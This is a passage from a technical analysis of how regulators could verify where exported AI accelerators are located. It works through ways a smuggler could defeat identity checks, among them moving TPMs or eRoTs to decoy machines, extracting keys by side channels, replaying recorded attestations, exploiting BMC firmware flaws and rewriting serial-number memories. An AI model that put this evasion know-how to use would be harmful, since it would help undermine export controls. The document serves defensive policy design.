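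Under the strict version, an honest owner would lose the package's identity if one of the MI300X's eight compute dies failed, even if the other seven still worked. Altered firmware could also supply the old list of public keys without challenging any of the dies, because public keys aren't secret, so the identity die's permanent startup code would have to issue the challenges itself.

### A package whose compute dies have failed

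A package's identity die could plausibly still respond to identity checks after its compute dies have failed. In Arm's specification, each die's security processor begins its startup independently, and the small processors that produce an H100's signed report do none of the AI arithmetic. It is not publicly known how much of a Blackwell or an MI300X could fail before it stopped signing.

Accelerator A can sign but is useless for anything else. It can't serve as a decoy for a working accelerator, B, because its certificate identifies it as A, so its answers count only towards A's entry in the registry. If the owner ships B to Shenzhen, B stops answering and the registry shows that it is missing. The registry still overstates how much computing the Malaysian site can do, because it counts A.

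Avellar and Grunewald would have the exporter or the owner enter each accelerator's identity in a registry. If the registry accepted owners' entries without checking them, A could become useful. A dishonest buyer could import 100 new accelerators, acquire 100 broken, unregistered ones of the same model, and enter the broken ones' keys. Checks on all 100 entries would then get responses from Malaysia while the new accelerators ran in Shenzhen.

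Warranty replacements create a similar vulnerability. Suppose A fails and the maker sends a new accelerator, C. If the registry lists C under A's existing entry without recording C's own key, A can still answer identity checks for that entry after C has been sent to Shenzhen.

The maker could prevent both tricks by giving the registry each accelerator's public key before the accelerator ships. A replacement would then need its own entry. The registry should close the old entry only after the maker has received the failed package and revoked its certificate. Otherwise an owner could report a working accelerator as scrapped and show an inspector a different package with a false label. A completely dead package would be more convincing than one with a live identity die, because the inspector could challenge a live die and learn which accelerator it really was.

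### Can anyone take the dies apart?

With a careful registry, the smuggler would have to remove working compute dies from a package and leave its identity die behind. The connections are very small. Das Sharma gives spacings of 25 to 55 micrometres for dies on an interposer, against roughly a millimetre for the solder balls under a large package. One of the standard's layouts fits 225 contacts for a single link into about 0.39 millimetres of die edge, and a die needs many more for power and memory. The maker also fills the gap under each die with epoxy, which hardens and supports the joints as the package heats and cools. In the MI300X, the compute dies are bonded to the I/O dies copper to copper, so there is no solder to melt.

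Failure analysts remove dies from finished packages, but they usually want to inspect only one part and can destroy the others, for example by grinding away an interposer or cutting through a neighbouring die. Even the part they want may only have to last until they have imaged it. Zonenberg and colleagues, for instance, got their key from a microcontroller that never worked again.

A smuggler needs the die to work after it is removed from its package. It has to come off without cracking, and its contacts have to be clean and level enough to bond again. It then needs memory, power, a new interposer with the right wiring, and an identity die that will start it. UCIe can switch off bad lanes, which could compensate for a few damaged data contacts but not for a cracked die.

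Manufacturers' practices suggest that it is difficult to remove a die from a finished package and reuse it. They test dies before bonding them because one bad die can force them to scrap the whole package, including its expensive memory. They have the original drawings and the bonding machines, and they would save a lot of money if they could routinely recover good dies from failed packages. A factory can sometimes lift a misplaced die before the epoxy goes in, but a finished accelerator is past that stage. There appears to be no public account of anyone removing compute dies from a Blackwell or an MI300X and running them again. This is weaker evidence than a failed attempt would be, since few laboratories have had a reason to try. Arm's list of threats covers attackers who swap chiplets in the supply chain or probe the links in a finished package, but not attackers who take out a die to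 reuse it.

Even a laboratory that mastered the technique would lose some accelerators. Let q be the chance that a die survives removal, r the chance that it bonds successfully to a new interposer, and n the number of compute dies in a package. If survivors from different packages can be combined and one bad bond ruins the rebuilt package, each working accelerator uses up an average of

1/(q × rⁿ)

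original packages. With q and r both at 90 per cent, which are invented and probably generous figures, that is 1.4 packages for a design with two compute dies and 2.6 for one with eight. Losses among the memory stacks would add to this.

If Blackwell's only key is in one of its two compute dies, the smuggler would also have to leave half of each GPU's compute in Malaysia. That would double the figure to about 2.7, and a GPU rebuilt from the remaining dies might not start without a root of trust. The smuggler could avoid lifting the dies by cutting the package between them, but this would sever wiring in the interposer and the layers below, and would yield at most half a GPU for each identity left behind.

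If the key is in an I/O die, the smuggler needs replacement I/O dies, which AMD doesn't sell separately. He could take them from accelerators whose compute dies have failed. A list of dies would help the regulator in Malaysia, because the identity die left there would have to report that its compute dies were missing. The list wouldn't stop the rebuilt accelerator from working in Shenzhen, where nobody asks for a report, unless the replacement I/O die was designed to start only compute dies it recognised.

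## What if the key sits in a separate security chip?

A security chip on a circuit board is far easier to move than a die in a finished package, because removing the die would probably ruin it. The security chip has its own package and relatively few contacts, and it works on any board that gives it power and the right data connection. If a location check accepts a signature from such a chip, a smuggler can leave the chip in Malaysia and send the accelerators to Shenzhen without attacking the key.

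Separate security chips include TPMs, secure elements and external roots of trust (eRoTs). Their makers design them to protect a key even from someone with physical possession of the chip, but a signature from one proves only that the security chip is present. Under the 2009 ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Trusted Platform Module*, a TPM can authenticate itself unaided but needs help from other parts of the computer to attest to the computer's state. A TPM removed from a server can therefore still prove its identity.

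### How a TPM gets its keys

Each TPM contains a secret seed, a random number unique to that chip, and derives an endorsement key from it. The TPM's maker issues a certificate for this key. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) points out that without this certificate, the key would deserve no more trust than one anybody could generate in software.

The endorsement key normally only decrypts. For signing, the TPM generates a separate attestation key, and a certificate authority has to confirm that both keys are in the same chip:

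1. The server sends the authority the public half of the attestation key and the certificate for the endorsement key.
2. The authority checks the certificate, picks a random secret, and encrypts it so that only the endorsement key can recover it. The encrypted message also names the attestation key.
3. The TPM decrypts the message, but releases the secret only if it holds the attestation key that the message names.
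4. The server returns the secret, and the authority issues a certificate for the attestation key.

The server only passes messages along, so the exchange would also work if the TPM were in a different machine. Owners of Nvidia's GB200 switch trays don't need the exchange, because Nvidia supplies the TPM with its attestation key already certified.

Every report that a TPM generates begins with a fixed marker, and the TPM won't use an attestation key to sign outside data that begins with the same marker. An owner therefore can't write a false report and have the TPM sign it, but can still influence what goes into a genuine one.

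A TPM cannot inspect the server around it. During startup, code on the CPU sends it one digest after another, and the TPM adds each digest m to a register R:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

Here ‖ joins two values and H computes a digest. The final value depends on every digest and on their order, so malicious software that starts late can't erase the evidence of what ran before it. But the TPM accepts whatever arrives over its wires. If a small computer sends a transplanted TPM the same digests the real server sent, in the same order, the registers end up with the same values and the TPM signs them.

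The TPM standard assumes this won't happen. The Trusted Computing Group counts the first startup code and the connections between the CPU, motherboard and TPM among the parts everyone has to trust. That is reasonable when the owner wants to detect malware, but a smuggler who owns the server controls all those parts.

### What a platform certificate promises

The standard's authors know that a TPM's signature doesn't identify the machine around it. Their library distinguishes six kinds of attestation:

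1. The TPM's maker certifies that the TPM is genuine.
2. The computer's maker certifies that a particular computer contains a genuine TPM and a trusted path to it.
3. A certificate authority certifies that an attestation key is in a genuine TPM.
4. The TPM signs a statement about another key that it holds.
5. The TPM signs measurements of the computer's software.
6. A third party certifies which measurements belong to which software.

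Only a platform certificate, a statement from the computer maker, ties a TPM to a machine. The library describes it as assurance of the "physical binding" between the two. *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025), a later Trusted Computing Group document, also refers readers to platform certificates to confirm that the expected TPM is in the expected device.

The certificate binds the TPM to the machine only through a signed record, which doesn't make the TPM any harder to remove. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020), the certificate records the machine's security properties and configuration as shipped. The issuer should be satisfied that the machine contains the TPM before signing, and the certificate should stay valid for the machine's working life.

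The profile lists replacing the TPM as a reason to revoke the certificate. An honest owner might report a replacement made during a repair, but a smuggler would not report a transplant. The original TPM keeps responding from Malaysia, so the registry shows no replacement. The server in Shenzhen can have a new TPM or none, because nobody there asks it for a certificate.

Platform certificates can also list a machine's components, along with their serial numbers (including the motherboard's) and the addresses of its network cards. The 2020 profile makes this list optional and classes it as "not security related". The machine's own serial number is optional too. If the maker includes it, it must be one that customers can see, such as the number on a label. A smuggler can move that label to a dummy server, so an inspector who compared it with the certificate could find that they match.

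When a reseller changes a machine's components, it can issue a "delta" certificate that records the change, but not for a replaced TPM. Someone who secretly removed eight GPUs would not issue one, so the original certificate would still list them.

The current version, which the Trusted Computing Group published in January 2026, extends the scheme to other roots of trust, including those that use DICE. Any organisation can issue a platform certificate, so the verifier has to decide which issuers to trust. A regulator could require the server's maker to issue one that lists every GPU and refers to each GPU's own certificate, an option the 2020 profile already allowed. The platform certificate would only tell the regulator which eight GPU keys to challenge. The evidence that the GPUs were there would come from the challenges.

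### Following a moved chip through the checks

Suppose a registry identifies a server with eight H100s by its TPM's attestation key, as Avellar and Grunewald's proposal would allow. On many server motherboards, the TPM is a small plug-in module. Unless the server's maker has paired the module with the motherboard, a technician can pull it out, plug it into a cheap decoy in Malaysia, and ship the server elsewhere. The table shows the results of a verifier's checks on this TPM and on an eRoT that someone has moved from a GPU board.

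| Check | Moved TPM | Moved eRoT | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate, revocation status, signature and nonce | Passes | Passes | The security chip and its certificate issuer |
| Response time | Passes | Passes | The landmark's clock |
| Firmware measurements | Passes if the decoy sends the expected digests | Passes if the decoy has flash memory with the expected contents | The smuggler |
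| Platform certificate | Passes, because it still names this TPM | Passes if it names this eRoT | A file from the server's maker |
| Serial numbers and component list | Passes | Passes | The smuggler, through the decoy's software |
| Challenge to each GPU's own key | Fails | Fails | The GPUs |

The two chips pass the firmware check in different ways. An eRoT reads the flash memory itself, so a smuggler can't simply send it false digests. But he can move the original flash chips along with the eRoT or install copies. The contents are the same either way, so the eRoT has no change to report.

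A TPM's signed report includes one trace of the move: a count of the TPM's restarts, which goes up when someone unplugs the TPM and powers it on again. An ordinary reboot also raises the count, so an increase would be suspicious only if the owner had claimed that the server was never off.

A secure element gives the verifier even less to check, because it typically signs what the host sends it and measures nothing. The firmware row in the table therefore wouldn't apply.

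A verifier can expose the decoy by challenging the GPUs, since the decoy has no GPU keys and the GPUs in Shenzhen are too far away for it to relay their answer in time. But a verifier who does this no longer needs the TPM to identify the server.

An even easier version of this attack is possible because the GPU modules sit on a separate board. The smuggler can leave the whole motherboard in Malaysia, with its TPM in place, and ship the GPU board for use with another motherboard. The TPM then measures real firmware on the machine it has a certificate for. The smuggler has to falsify only the component list, and even a paired TPM works as usual.

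The eRoT on a GPU board identifies the GPU better than the TPM does, because it stays with the GPU unless someone removes it from the board. But NVIDIA supports only its own certificates on eRoTs, so a regulator that inspected a board would have to record the result in its own registry instead of in a certificate on the eRoT.

### Intercepting signals on the board

A smuggler can leave the security chip in place and attach equipment to the wires that connect it to neighbouring components, then read or change the signals. *SoK*, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor's 2025 review of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, finds that careful use of cryptography could have prevented most of them.

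In the original Xbox games console, a key that decrypted part of the startup software travelled unencrypted across the board to the CPU. Microsoft had assumed the connection was too fast for amateurs to record, and a CPU with room for the secret code would have cost more. Hackers recorded the key and published it. Microsoft changed the key but kept the same hardware, so the new key could leak in the same way.

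The remedy is to encrypt secrets before they leave a chip, and to have chips authenticate each other and the data they exchange. The identity key in a TPM or eRoT doesn't need this encryption, because the private key never has to cross the board. An attacker who taps a TPM's wires sees the nonce and the signature, which aren't secret. For a location check, the danger is that the attacker can alter the measurements on their way to the TPM.

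An eRoT's measurements have a similar weakness. Harrison and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security researcher Trammell Hudson, in which a device on the wire between a flash chip and a BMC changes selected bits as the BMC reads them. The flash memory stays unmodified, so anyone who reads it directly finds nothing wrong. If an eRoT had measured the flash and such a device sat between the flash and the processor, the signed report could be correct about the memory but wrong about the running firmware. The H100 defends against this by having its own security processor check the firmware again inside the die.

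Attacks on a board are cheap compared with attacks on silicon. Harrison and colleagues estimate that the features an attacker must manipulate are 100 to a million times larger on a board than in a chip. Attackers use soldering irons and debugging equipment rather than ion beams. Chuang and colleagues' memory-bus attack was also cheap.

Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend treating the edge of each chip as the trust boundary. An attacker who finds nothing useful on the board must then attack a chip, which is harder. That could reasonably be enough protection for a games console, since opening a chip costs more than several games, but an attacker can justify spending more to break into a $30,000 accelerator.

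The approach also addresses a different problem from smuggling. It lets a processor refuse to work with an impostor chip, whereas a smuggler leaves the genuine security chip behind and wants a remote verifier to accept it. Harrison and colleagues mention attackers who move a chip to another board, but as a step towards extracting its secrets, for instance because its emissions are easier to measure there. A smuggler may not need to extract anything after moving the chip.

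Tamper detection could in principle catch the move. Researchers have proposed sensors that measure electrical properties of a board, such as its impedance, which vary with small manufacturing differences and change when someone modifies the board. Other researchers look for missing or added parts in photographs or X-rays. Because the board spends years in its owner's hands, a single inspection isn't enough. The sensors would have to stay active and report their results in a form the owner couldn't alter. Harrison and colleagues found few papers that measure how subtle an attack such sensors can detect, and no comprehensive study of how temperature and manufacturing differences affect them. A regulator would therefore have little basis for setting a threshold that catches smugglers without accusing honest owners.

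### Extracting the key from a security chip

Cloning a security chip is harder than moving it to another device, but researchers have extracted keys from some of the most carefully tested chips. In two studies, the French security company NinjaLab recovered signing keys from the radio emissions of chips as they signed. Both attacks exploited the fact that anyone who learns k, the random number used to make an ECDSA signature, can use it to compute the private key.

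Roche, Lomné and colleagues (2021), in *A Side Journey To Titan*, attacked Google's Titan security key, a small device that people use to prove their identity when they sign in. It keeps its secrets in a secure element made by NXP. The researchers first practised on a smart card with a similar chip, where they could choose the private key and so check their guesses. They then dissolved the Titan chip's packaging with acid, without breaking the chip, and placed a probe above the silicon. Each signature revealed a few scattered bits of k. By combining several thousand signatures, they recovered the private key for one account and could clone the device for that account.

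The chip belonged to an old generation that NXP was already replacing. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also worked on security keys from Feitian, which makes the Titan, and on a discontinued YubiKey, a similar device from Yubico.

In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) found a more serious flaw in chips from Infineon, one of the largest makers of secure elements. To sign, a chip has to calculate 1/k, and Infineon's software did this with a version of Euclid's algorithm whose steps took different amounts of time depending on the numbers. Infineon tried to hide k by first multiplying it by a random number, or mask, but the mask was only 32 bits long. That leaves about four billion possibilities, few enough for a computer to search.

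| | Titan study | EUCLEAK |
|---|---|---|
| Keys extracted from | NXP chip in the Google Titan | Infineon chips in a YubiKey 5Ci and a Feitian smart card |
| Access | About 10 hours, with the chip's package open | A few minutes, with the package closed |
| Equipment | About $12,000 | About €10,000 |
| Computing afterwards | About 6 hours | About 24 hours, or under 1 hour with more preparation |
| Does the chip survive? | Yes | Yes |
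| Remedy | Newer chips; a signature counter can expose some clones | New software, which most existing chips can't install |

The equipment cost given for EUCLEAK covers the set-up that Roche considers sufficient. For the YubiKey, he used a better oscilloscope, which added about €30,000. The figures also exclude the original research, which took two years with long pauses. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group reproduced the attack in only two weeks with its own laboratory equipment.

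EUCLEAK matters for servers mainly if it works on TPMs. Roche lists Infineon's TPMs among the affected products, but he didn't extract a key from one. He measured a TPM's emissions while it verified a signature and saw a pattern that matched the vulnerable calculation. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied that the TPM was vulnerable, but it developed a patch that makes the mask as long as k. Roche declined Infineon's offer of a patched TPM to test because he couldn't have checked the fix properly without the source code. The evidence is strong enough that a regulator should not rely on an unpatched Infineon TPM, at least for ECDSA signatures.

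The difference in access time matters for large-scale smuggling. Suppose each of the estimated 1,700 servers in the Super Micro case had one vulnerable TPM. If measuring each TPM took five minutes, a single set-up running continuously could record them all in six days. At ten hours each, as in the Titan study, it would take almost two years.

A smuggler who can unplug a TPM has little need to copy its key. Copying the key is still useful if the TPM is hard to remove or paired with its motherboard, and it creates a timing problem that a transplanted TPM does not. A TPM can take most of a second to sign, while an ordinary computer with a copy of the key can sign in about a millisecond. If a landmark subtracts the TPM's signing time as processing, that computer could answer from Shenzhen and still appear to be in Malaysia, without a decoy there.

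Counters offer limited protection against cloning. The Titan includes a number in each response that goes up with every use, so a website can detect a clone if the number fails to increase. In chip tracking, a smuggler could avoid this check by keeping the original from responding, so that the registry receives no conflicting numbers.

### What the accelerator loses

Moving the security chip is worthwhile only if the accelerator still works without it, which is almost certainly true if the chip is a TPM. The Trusted Computing Group describes the TPM as a component that lets others find out whether a system has been compromised. It helps to stop the system from starting only in some uses, which the owner normally chooses and can undo before removing the TPM. One example is tying the key for an encrypted disk to the TPM. The owner can also fit a new TPM, which will have a different identity,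 but the GPUs have no known need for the old one.

An eRoT is more active, because it starts before the GPU and controls the GPU's firmware memory. Dell's support article *PowerEdge* gives evidence that the eRoT is a separate chip with its own software. It names an update file for the H100 module's eRoT, and the file name includes CEC1736, the Microchip part that Gu and colleagues had identified.

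Nvidia doesn't appear to have published what an H100 board does if someone removes its eRoT. The available documents describe less drastic events:

- NVIDIA's firmware guide for its DGX H100 and H200 servers has separate update procedures for the eRoT of the BMC and the eRoT of the motherboard's startup firmware. Those eRoTs therefore have updatable firmware of their own too.
- NVIDIA's *Known Issues*, a list of firmware problems in systems with Grace CPUs, explains that the CPU and its eRoT try a second copy of the startup firmware if the first is corrupt or fails to start. The eRoT thus helps the system recover from damaged firmware, but the document doesn't cover a missing eRoT.

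If the forum thread on Nvidia's root of trust is right that some H100 boards have no eRoT, the GPU itself can start without one. A board designed around an eRoT could still fail to start without it, perhaps because the board keeps the GPU switched off until the eRoT has approved the firmware, or because the GPU can't reach its flash memory without the eRoT.

Whether a substitute chip would fix this depends on what the GPU requires. If the GPU only needs an electrical signal and a readable flash memory, another chip could probably provide both. Harrison and colleagues point out that cryptography can't protect simple digital signals, because an on/off signal carries no proof of who sent it. If the GPU required a signed answer from one particular eRoT, no substitute would work without that eRoT's key. No public evidence shows that the H100 requires this.

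The smuggler in Shenzhen could take a genuine eRoT from a broken or unwanted GPU board. It would have a different identity from the original chip, but the smuggler only needs a chip that lets the GPU start.

The smuggler may not need altered firmware for the GPU either. The GPU's permanent code accepts any firmware with a valid Nvidia signature, and the genuine firmware has one whether or not the original eRoT is there. He would need altered firmware only if the genuine version didn't run without that eRoT. He would then have to get past the signature check inside the die, probably with a voltage fault, which would take much more skill than replacing a chip.

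A laboratory could settle most of this by removing the eRoT from one H100 module and switching the module on. The test would cost little if the laboratory already owned the hardware, and regulators should want the result before they accept an eRoT's signature as proof that a GPU is present.

### What separate chips do better

Roche explains that makers of separate security chips keep the hardware, software and communication as simple as possible, which leaves less to attack and makes the design easier to check. Independent laboratories test the chips under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. At its highest levels, testers assume a capable attacker who has the chip in hand. Nvidia's GPU protections, by contrast, are not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

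Certification doesn't guarantee that a chip is secure. Infineon's flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations. These chips also use older manufacturing processes. Roche gives 40 nanometres as the most common for smart cards, so their features are much larger than an H100's and easier to image. However, a secure element may have defences that an ordinary chip lacks.

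A flawed security chip is also easier to replace than a flawed GPU. A flaw in a GPU's permanent code lasts as long as the GPU, but if an attacker can extract keys from a TPM, the owner can fit a different model for a small fraction of the server's price. The new TPM has a new key, though, so the regulator would need an inspector to confirm that it had been installed in the right server.

Better protection for the key does little against a smuggler who can more cheaply move the security chip. A registry could still use separate chips by recording their keys alongside the GPUs' keys and challenging all of them. If the TPM changed but the GPUs stayed the same, that would show that someone had worked on the server, and might justify a visit. The registry should still use the GPU keys to check whether the GPUs are there.

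An exporter could also retrofit existing boards with a certified secure element without waiting for new silicon. This is especially attractive for accelerators that have no usable identity key. But those boards worked without the chip before, so they should work again if someone removes it.

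## What if the identity comes from the management controller or a board memory?

Makers of TPMs and secure elements try to protect the key even from someone who has the chip. Makers of baseboard management controllers (BMCs) usually don't, and a typical board memory holds plain data that anyone can read and copy. Servers still use both to identify themselves because the parts are already there and software can query them easily. A verifier can safely use a BMC to carry messages to and from a component that has its own key, but it should trust information that comes from the BMC itself only as much as it trusts the server's owner.

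### What a BMC does in an AI server

A BMC has its own processor, memory and flash storage. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* explains that administrators use the BMC to update firmware, control how the server starts, and monitor temperature, power draw and fan speed. Servers such as Nvidia's eight-GPU DGX H100 rely on one. Nvidia's GPU boards add another controller, the HGX Management Controller (HMC), which manages the GPUs and reports to the BMC.

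Moore points out in *Lights Out* (2026), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, that a BMC runs on standby power. It starts before the main processors, keeps running after they shut down, and stops only when someone cuts the server's power. A reply from a BMC therefore doesn't show that the server has GPUs or that they are switched on.

A BMC could play three roles in identifying an accelerator:

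1. It could hold an identity key in its own storage and sign with it.
2. It could report inventory data, such as the GPUs' serial numbers.
3. It could pass on statements that other components have signed.

### Keys in the BMC's own storage

No maker is known to keep an accelerator's identity key in a BMC. Someone adding location checks to existing servers might still be tempted to put one there, because a BMC is programmable, always on, and often has its own network port.

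The way BMCs store other secrets is a warning. IPMI, an older management protocol that many BMCs still support, requires the BMC to know each account's exact password, so it can't store only a one-way digest. It has to encrypt the passwords and keep the decryption key somewhere. Moore compared where three of them keep it:

| BMC software | Where the decryption key is | What one key opens |
|---|---|---|
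| Supermicro | In the firmware, the same for every unit | Password databases from all the BMCs that use this firmware |
| OpenBMC, an open-source project | In a file beside the passwords | Every account on one BMC |
| Lenovo | In a secure element on the board | One board |

Nvidia's researchers also found encrypted passwords with the keys stored alongside them, in widely used firmware from American Megatrends (AMI).

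Moore's scans found 13,669 devices using a private key that was in the maker's published firmware. These keys protect network connections and don't identify accelerators. But a location scheme that stored its keys the same way would give every unit the same identity key, which anyone could download.

Even a unique key would be easy to clone if it were an ordinary file in the BMC. The owner could copy a few dozen bytes without opening a chip, and the server would keep working. A secure element, as on Lenovo's boards, could prevent this if it did the signing itself, but a smuggler could still move the secure element.

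### Inventory that nobody has signed

A BMC compiles its inventory by querying the server's other components over an internal management bus. According to Moore, this path has no authentication, and the BMC accepts data from any component on the bus. Even an uncompromised BMC can therefore report false inventory. In principle, a cheap circuit on the bus could identify itself as eight H100s, and the BMC would list eight H100s.

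An owner who controls the BMC's software doesn't need the circuit. In 2021, researchers found malware called iLOBleed on HPE's BMCs. It faked firmware upgrades while staying in place, and administrators could check which version was running only through the BMC itself.

Some inventory may be editable without malicious software. On two generations of HPE BMC, the firmware lists the command that rewrites a memory module's identity as open to ordinary users as well as administrators. Moore cautions that he read this from the firmware and that the device may enforce different permissions.

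### Passing on signed answers

Nvidia's servers offer a safer arrangement through Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers. For a component with its own root of trust, the exchange works like this:

1. The verifier logs in to the BMC, names a component, and supplies a 256-bit nonce.
2. The BMC sends the nonce to that component's root of trust.
3. The root of trust signs the nonce and its measurements.
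4. The BMC returns the result, and the verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce.

According to NVIDIA, only the components that sign can access the private keys. The BMC doesn't have them, so it can't forge an answer or change one without invalidating the signature. It can still delay or withhold the answer, which a regulator would treat like any other missed ping. The BMC could also forward the nonce to another machine, but this would be an ordinary relay, which works only if that machine has the key the verifier expects.

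The verifier still has to request the right key, because a card can have more than one. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, part of the manual for its BlueField network cards, lists two roots of trust that answer the same command in the same format: a security controller that reports on the card's processor and network hardware, and the BMC's own eRoT.

### When the BMC chooses the challenge

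Protection against replay depends on the verifier choosing the nonce. The BlueField manual tells clients to generate a new one for every request, but one of its example requests omits it. On the GB200 switch tray, one of the two interfaces makes the nonce optional, and the BMC generates one if the verifier doesn't. The nonce is also optional in HPE's version of the command.

This is harmless for an administrator who trusts the BMC. But if a smuggler controls the BMC, a nonce from it doesn't prove when the component signed. Suppose a regulator checks a server once a day without supplying a nonce. Before shipping the GPUs to Shenzhen, the owner could collect 365 signed answers, each with a different nonce. Altered software on the BMC in Malaysia could then return one a day for a year, and every signature would be genuine. The recordings would stop working only when the regulator required newer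 firmware, because they contain measurements of the old firmware.

Recording answers is useless if the verifier picks the nonce at random. A 256-bit nonce has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so an attacker with a billion recorded answers has about a 1 in 10⁶⁸ chance of having the right one.

BlueField's BMC also writes a log entry each time someone requests measurements. The log could help an honest administrator notice unusual activity, but it couldn't establish whether an answer was fresh, because the BMC itself keeps the log.

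### Flaws that matter when the owner is the suspect

BMCs have a long record of security flaws. The usual severity scores, from 0 to 10, are higher for flaws that a stranger can exploit over a network. A smuggler already has the administrator's password for his own server, so he gains little from a flaw that lets strangers in. He gains more from one that lets an administrator replace software the maker meant to lock.

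The AMI flaw CVE-2024-54085 (its number in the public catalogue of security flaws) is the best-known example of a flaw that lets outsiders in. It allowed an attacker to bypass the login to MegaRAC, AMI's BMC software, and gain full administrative access. Eclypsium, the firmware security company that discovered it, notes that it received the maximum severity score of 10. The Hacker News (2025) listed HPE's Cray XD670, an eight-GPU server, among the machines confirmed as vulnerable, along with models from Asus and ASRockRack. AMI released patches on 11 March 2025, and HPE and Lenovo issued their own updates.

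In March, nobody had evidence that attackers were using the flaw. On 25 June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. NVD's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 16 July as the deadline for action, which federal agencies had to meet. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says this was the first BMC flaw on the list.

The flaw threatens honest owners more than it helps smugglers. Eclypsium warns that an intruder could trap servers in endless restarts or destroy hardware by raising its voltage. Either attack could make an honest owner's accelerators miss their pings, so a regulator shouldn't treat missed pings alone as proof of smuggling.

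Supermicro's flaws have lower severity scores but would be more useful to a smuggler. They let an administrator install altered BMC firmware despite the signature check that should reject it. Nvidia's security researchers found the original flaw, and Supermicro patched it in January 2025. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes how the security company Binarly bypassed that patch and found a similar flaw on other Supermicro boards, which also defeated the BMC's root-of-trust feature. Binarly's two findings scored 6.6 and 6.4 (The Hacker News, September 2025).

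Supermicro patched those two flaws, and Binarly got past the patches again. Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC safety instructions January 2026* scores the two resulting flaws 7.2 each. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, examined the January 2026 patches and concluded that they finally solve the problem, but he had two reservations. Supermicro hadn't changed its signing keys, and on one board the new checks run inside the BMC's operating system, where someone who already had full control could bypass them. The public records for two of these flaws, from GCVE (2025) and MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, showed no known attacks.

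Ivanov demonstrated the flaws on two single-processor motherboards, not on an eight-GPU server. But one of the two checking methods is common across Supermicro's range, so a regulator shouldn't assume that the company's AI servers were unaffected.

Nvidia's HMC has had flaws that fit the smuggler's position even more closely, because they let a BMC administrator also become an HMC administrator. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) reported one such flaw in Hopper systems with eight GPUs, with a severity score of 8.1, after Nvidia had released an update. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23337* describes another in GB200, GB300 and B300 systems, with a severity score of 6.7 and no known attacks. An owner who exploited either flaw could alter what the HMC reported about the GPUs, but couldn't sign with the GPUs' keys.

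Nvidia found 18 flaws in AMI's firmware and developed nine working exploits, in a study that Moore dates to 2023. The team read sensitive files from the BMC and used the BMC to change the server's startup settings and turn off Secure Boot, which checks the signatures on startup software. Nvidia gave AMI the details so that AMI could patch the flaws.

### New findings in 2026

In August 2026, Moore reported 123 confirmed flaws in equipment from 31 vendors. He rated nine as critical and 14 as high severity. His team used language models to help take firmware apart and check possible flaws. The models processed 38 billion tokens (word fragments) in a month. Researchers will probably find more flaws as this kind of search gets cheaper.

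runZero, the company Moore runs, lists OpenBMC, Supermicro, HPE, Dell and AMI among the affected software, and was still withholding many details while vendors prepared fixes. OpenBMC matters most for AI servers, because Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro all build on it. Moore estimated that the new findings raised the share of devices an attacker could take over without a password from 2 to 23 per cent on the public internet, and from 8 to 29 per cent in a sample of internal company networks.

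On one vendor's BMCs, an administrator can gain full control of the operating system by restoring an unsigned configuration file, without changing the firmware. This finding is rated only medium, but it deserves a regulator's attention because a root of trust that measured only the firmware would probably not detect that the BMC was running the owner's code.

Also in 2026, Cisco disclosed a flaw in its management controller with a severity score of 9.8. According to runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities*, the flaw let a remote attacker change any user's password, including an administrator's.

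The table shows what each flaw could do to an identity that depended on the controller. The last two columns are inferences from the access each flaw gives, because none of these controllers is known to hold an accelerator's key.

| Flaws | Access needed | Could they expose a key stored in the controller? | Could they falsify inventory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI firmware, Nvidia's 18 findings | None for some, a login for others | Yes | Yes |
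| AMI, CVE-2024-54085 | Network | Yes, if the intruder then installs altered firmware | Yes |
| Supermicro, firmware checks | Administrator | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia HMC | BMC administrator | Yes, if the key is in the HMC | Yes |
| Cisco, CVE-2026-20093 | Network | Only if an administrator can read it | Yes, where an administrator can edit it |
| Moore's 123 findings | A login for most | Some could | Some could; those that only crash the BMC do neither |

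None of them would let a BMC forge a GPU's signature on a verifier's nonce.

### A management module that unplugs

On many servers, the BMC is soldered to the motherboard. The Open Compute Project's Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) specification instead puts it on a small card that plugs into the motherboard through a standard connector. The card can also carry a TPM, a root-of-trust chip and the flash memory for the server's startup firmware. This lets data-centre companies use one management design across several generations of servers, and replace a faulty card without replacing the motherboard.

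The card also makes a transplant easier. A smuggler who unplugs only a TPM leaves behind a BMC that may hold records of the original server. If he unplugs a DC-SCM, he can take the BMC, the TPM and the root of trust together, along with their logs, certificates and network addresses. A verifier who compared these parts with one another would find that they match, because they were moved together.

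In Malaysia, the decoy would need to supply the card with power and a network connection. The BMC could then probably answer without a working CPU, since it normally starts before the CPU does. A cheap computer could supply the TPM's measurements.

The server that went to Shenzhen would need a replacement card, because the motherboard needs the BMC to switch it on. The shared connector makes a replacement easier to find, although the card's firmware still has to suit the motherboard. A maker could pair a card with its motherboard so that neither worked with a substitute, but this would lose some of the convenience the standard is meant to provide. The smuggler could also get around the pairing by moving only the GPU board to another server.

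Requiring the GPUs to sign a challenge with their own keys would also expose this transplant. A signature from the motherboard would show only that the card and the motherboard were still together.

### Serial numbers in memories and on labels

Boards and modules often carry a small memory chip that stores their maker, model and serial number. Administrators use this data to order the right spare part. The common format for it, which comes from the IPMI standard, protects each block of data with a one-byte checksum,

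c = −(b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ) mod 256,

where b₁ to bₙ are the other bytes in the block. Software that reads the block adds up all the bytes, including c, and expects a multiple of 256. This catches most accidental errors, but the formula contains no secret. Anyone who changes the serial number can calculate a new checksum, and anyone who copies the whole block doesn't even need to.

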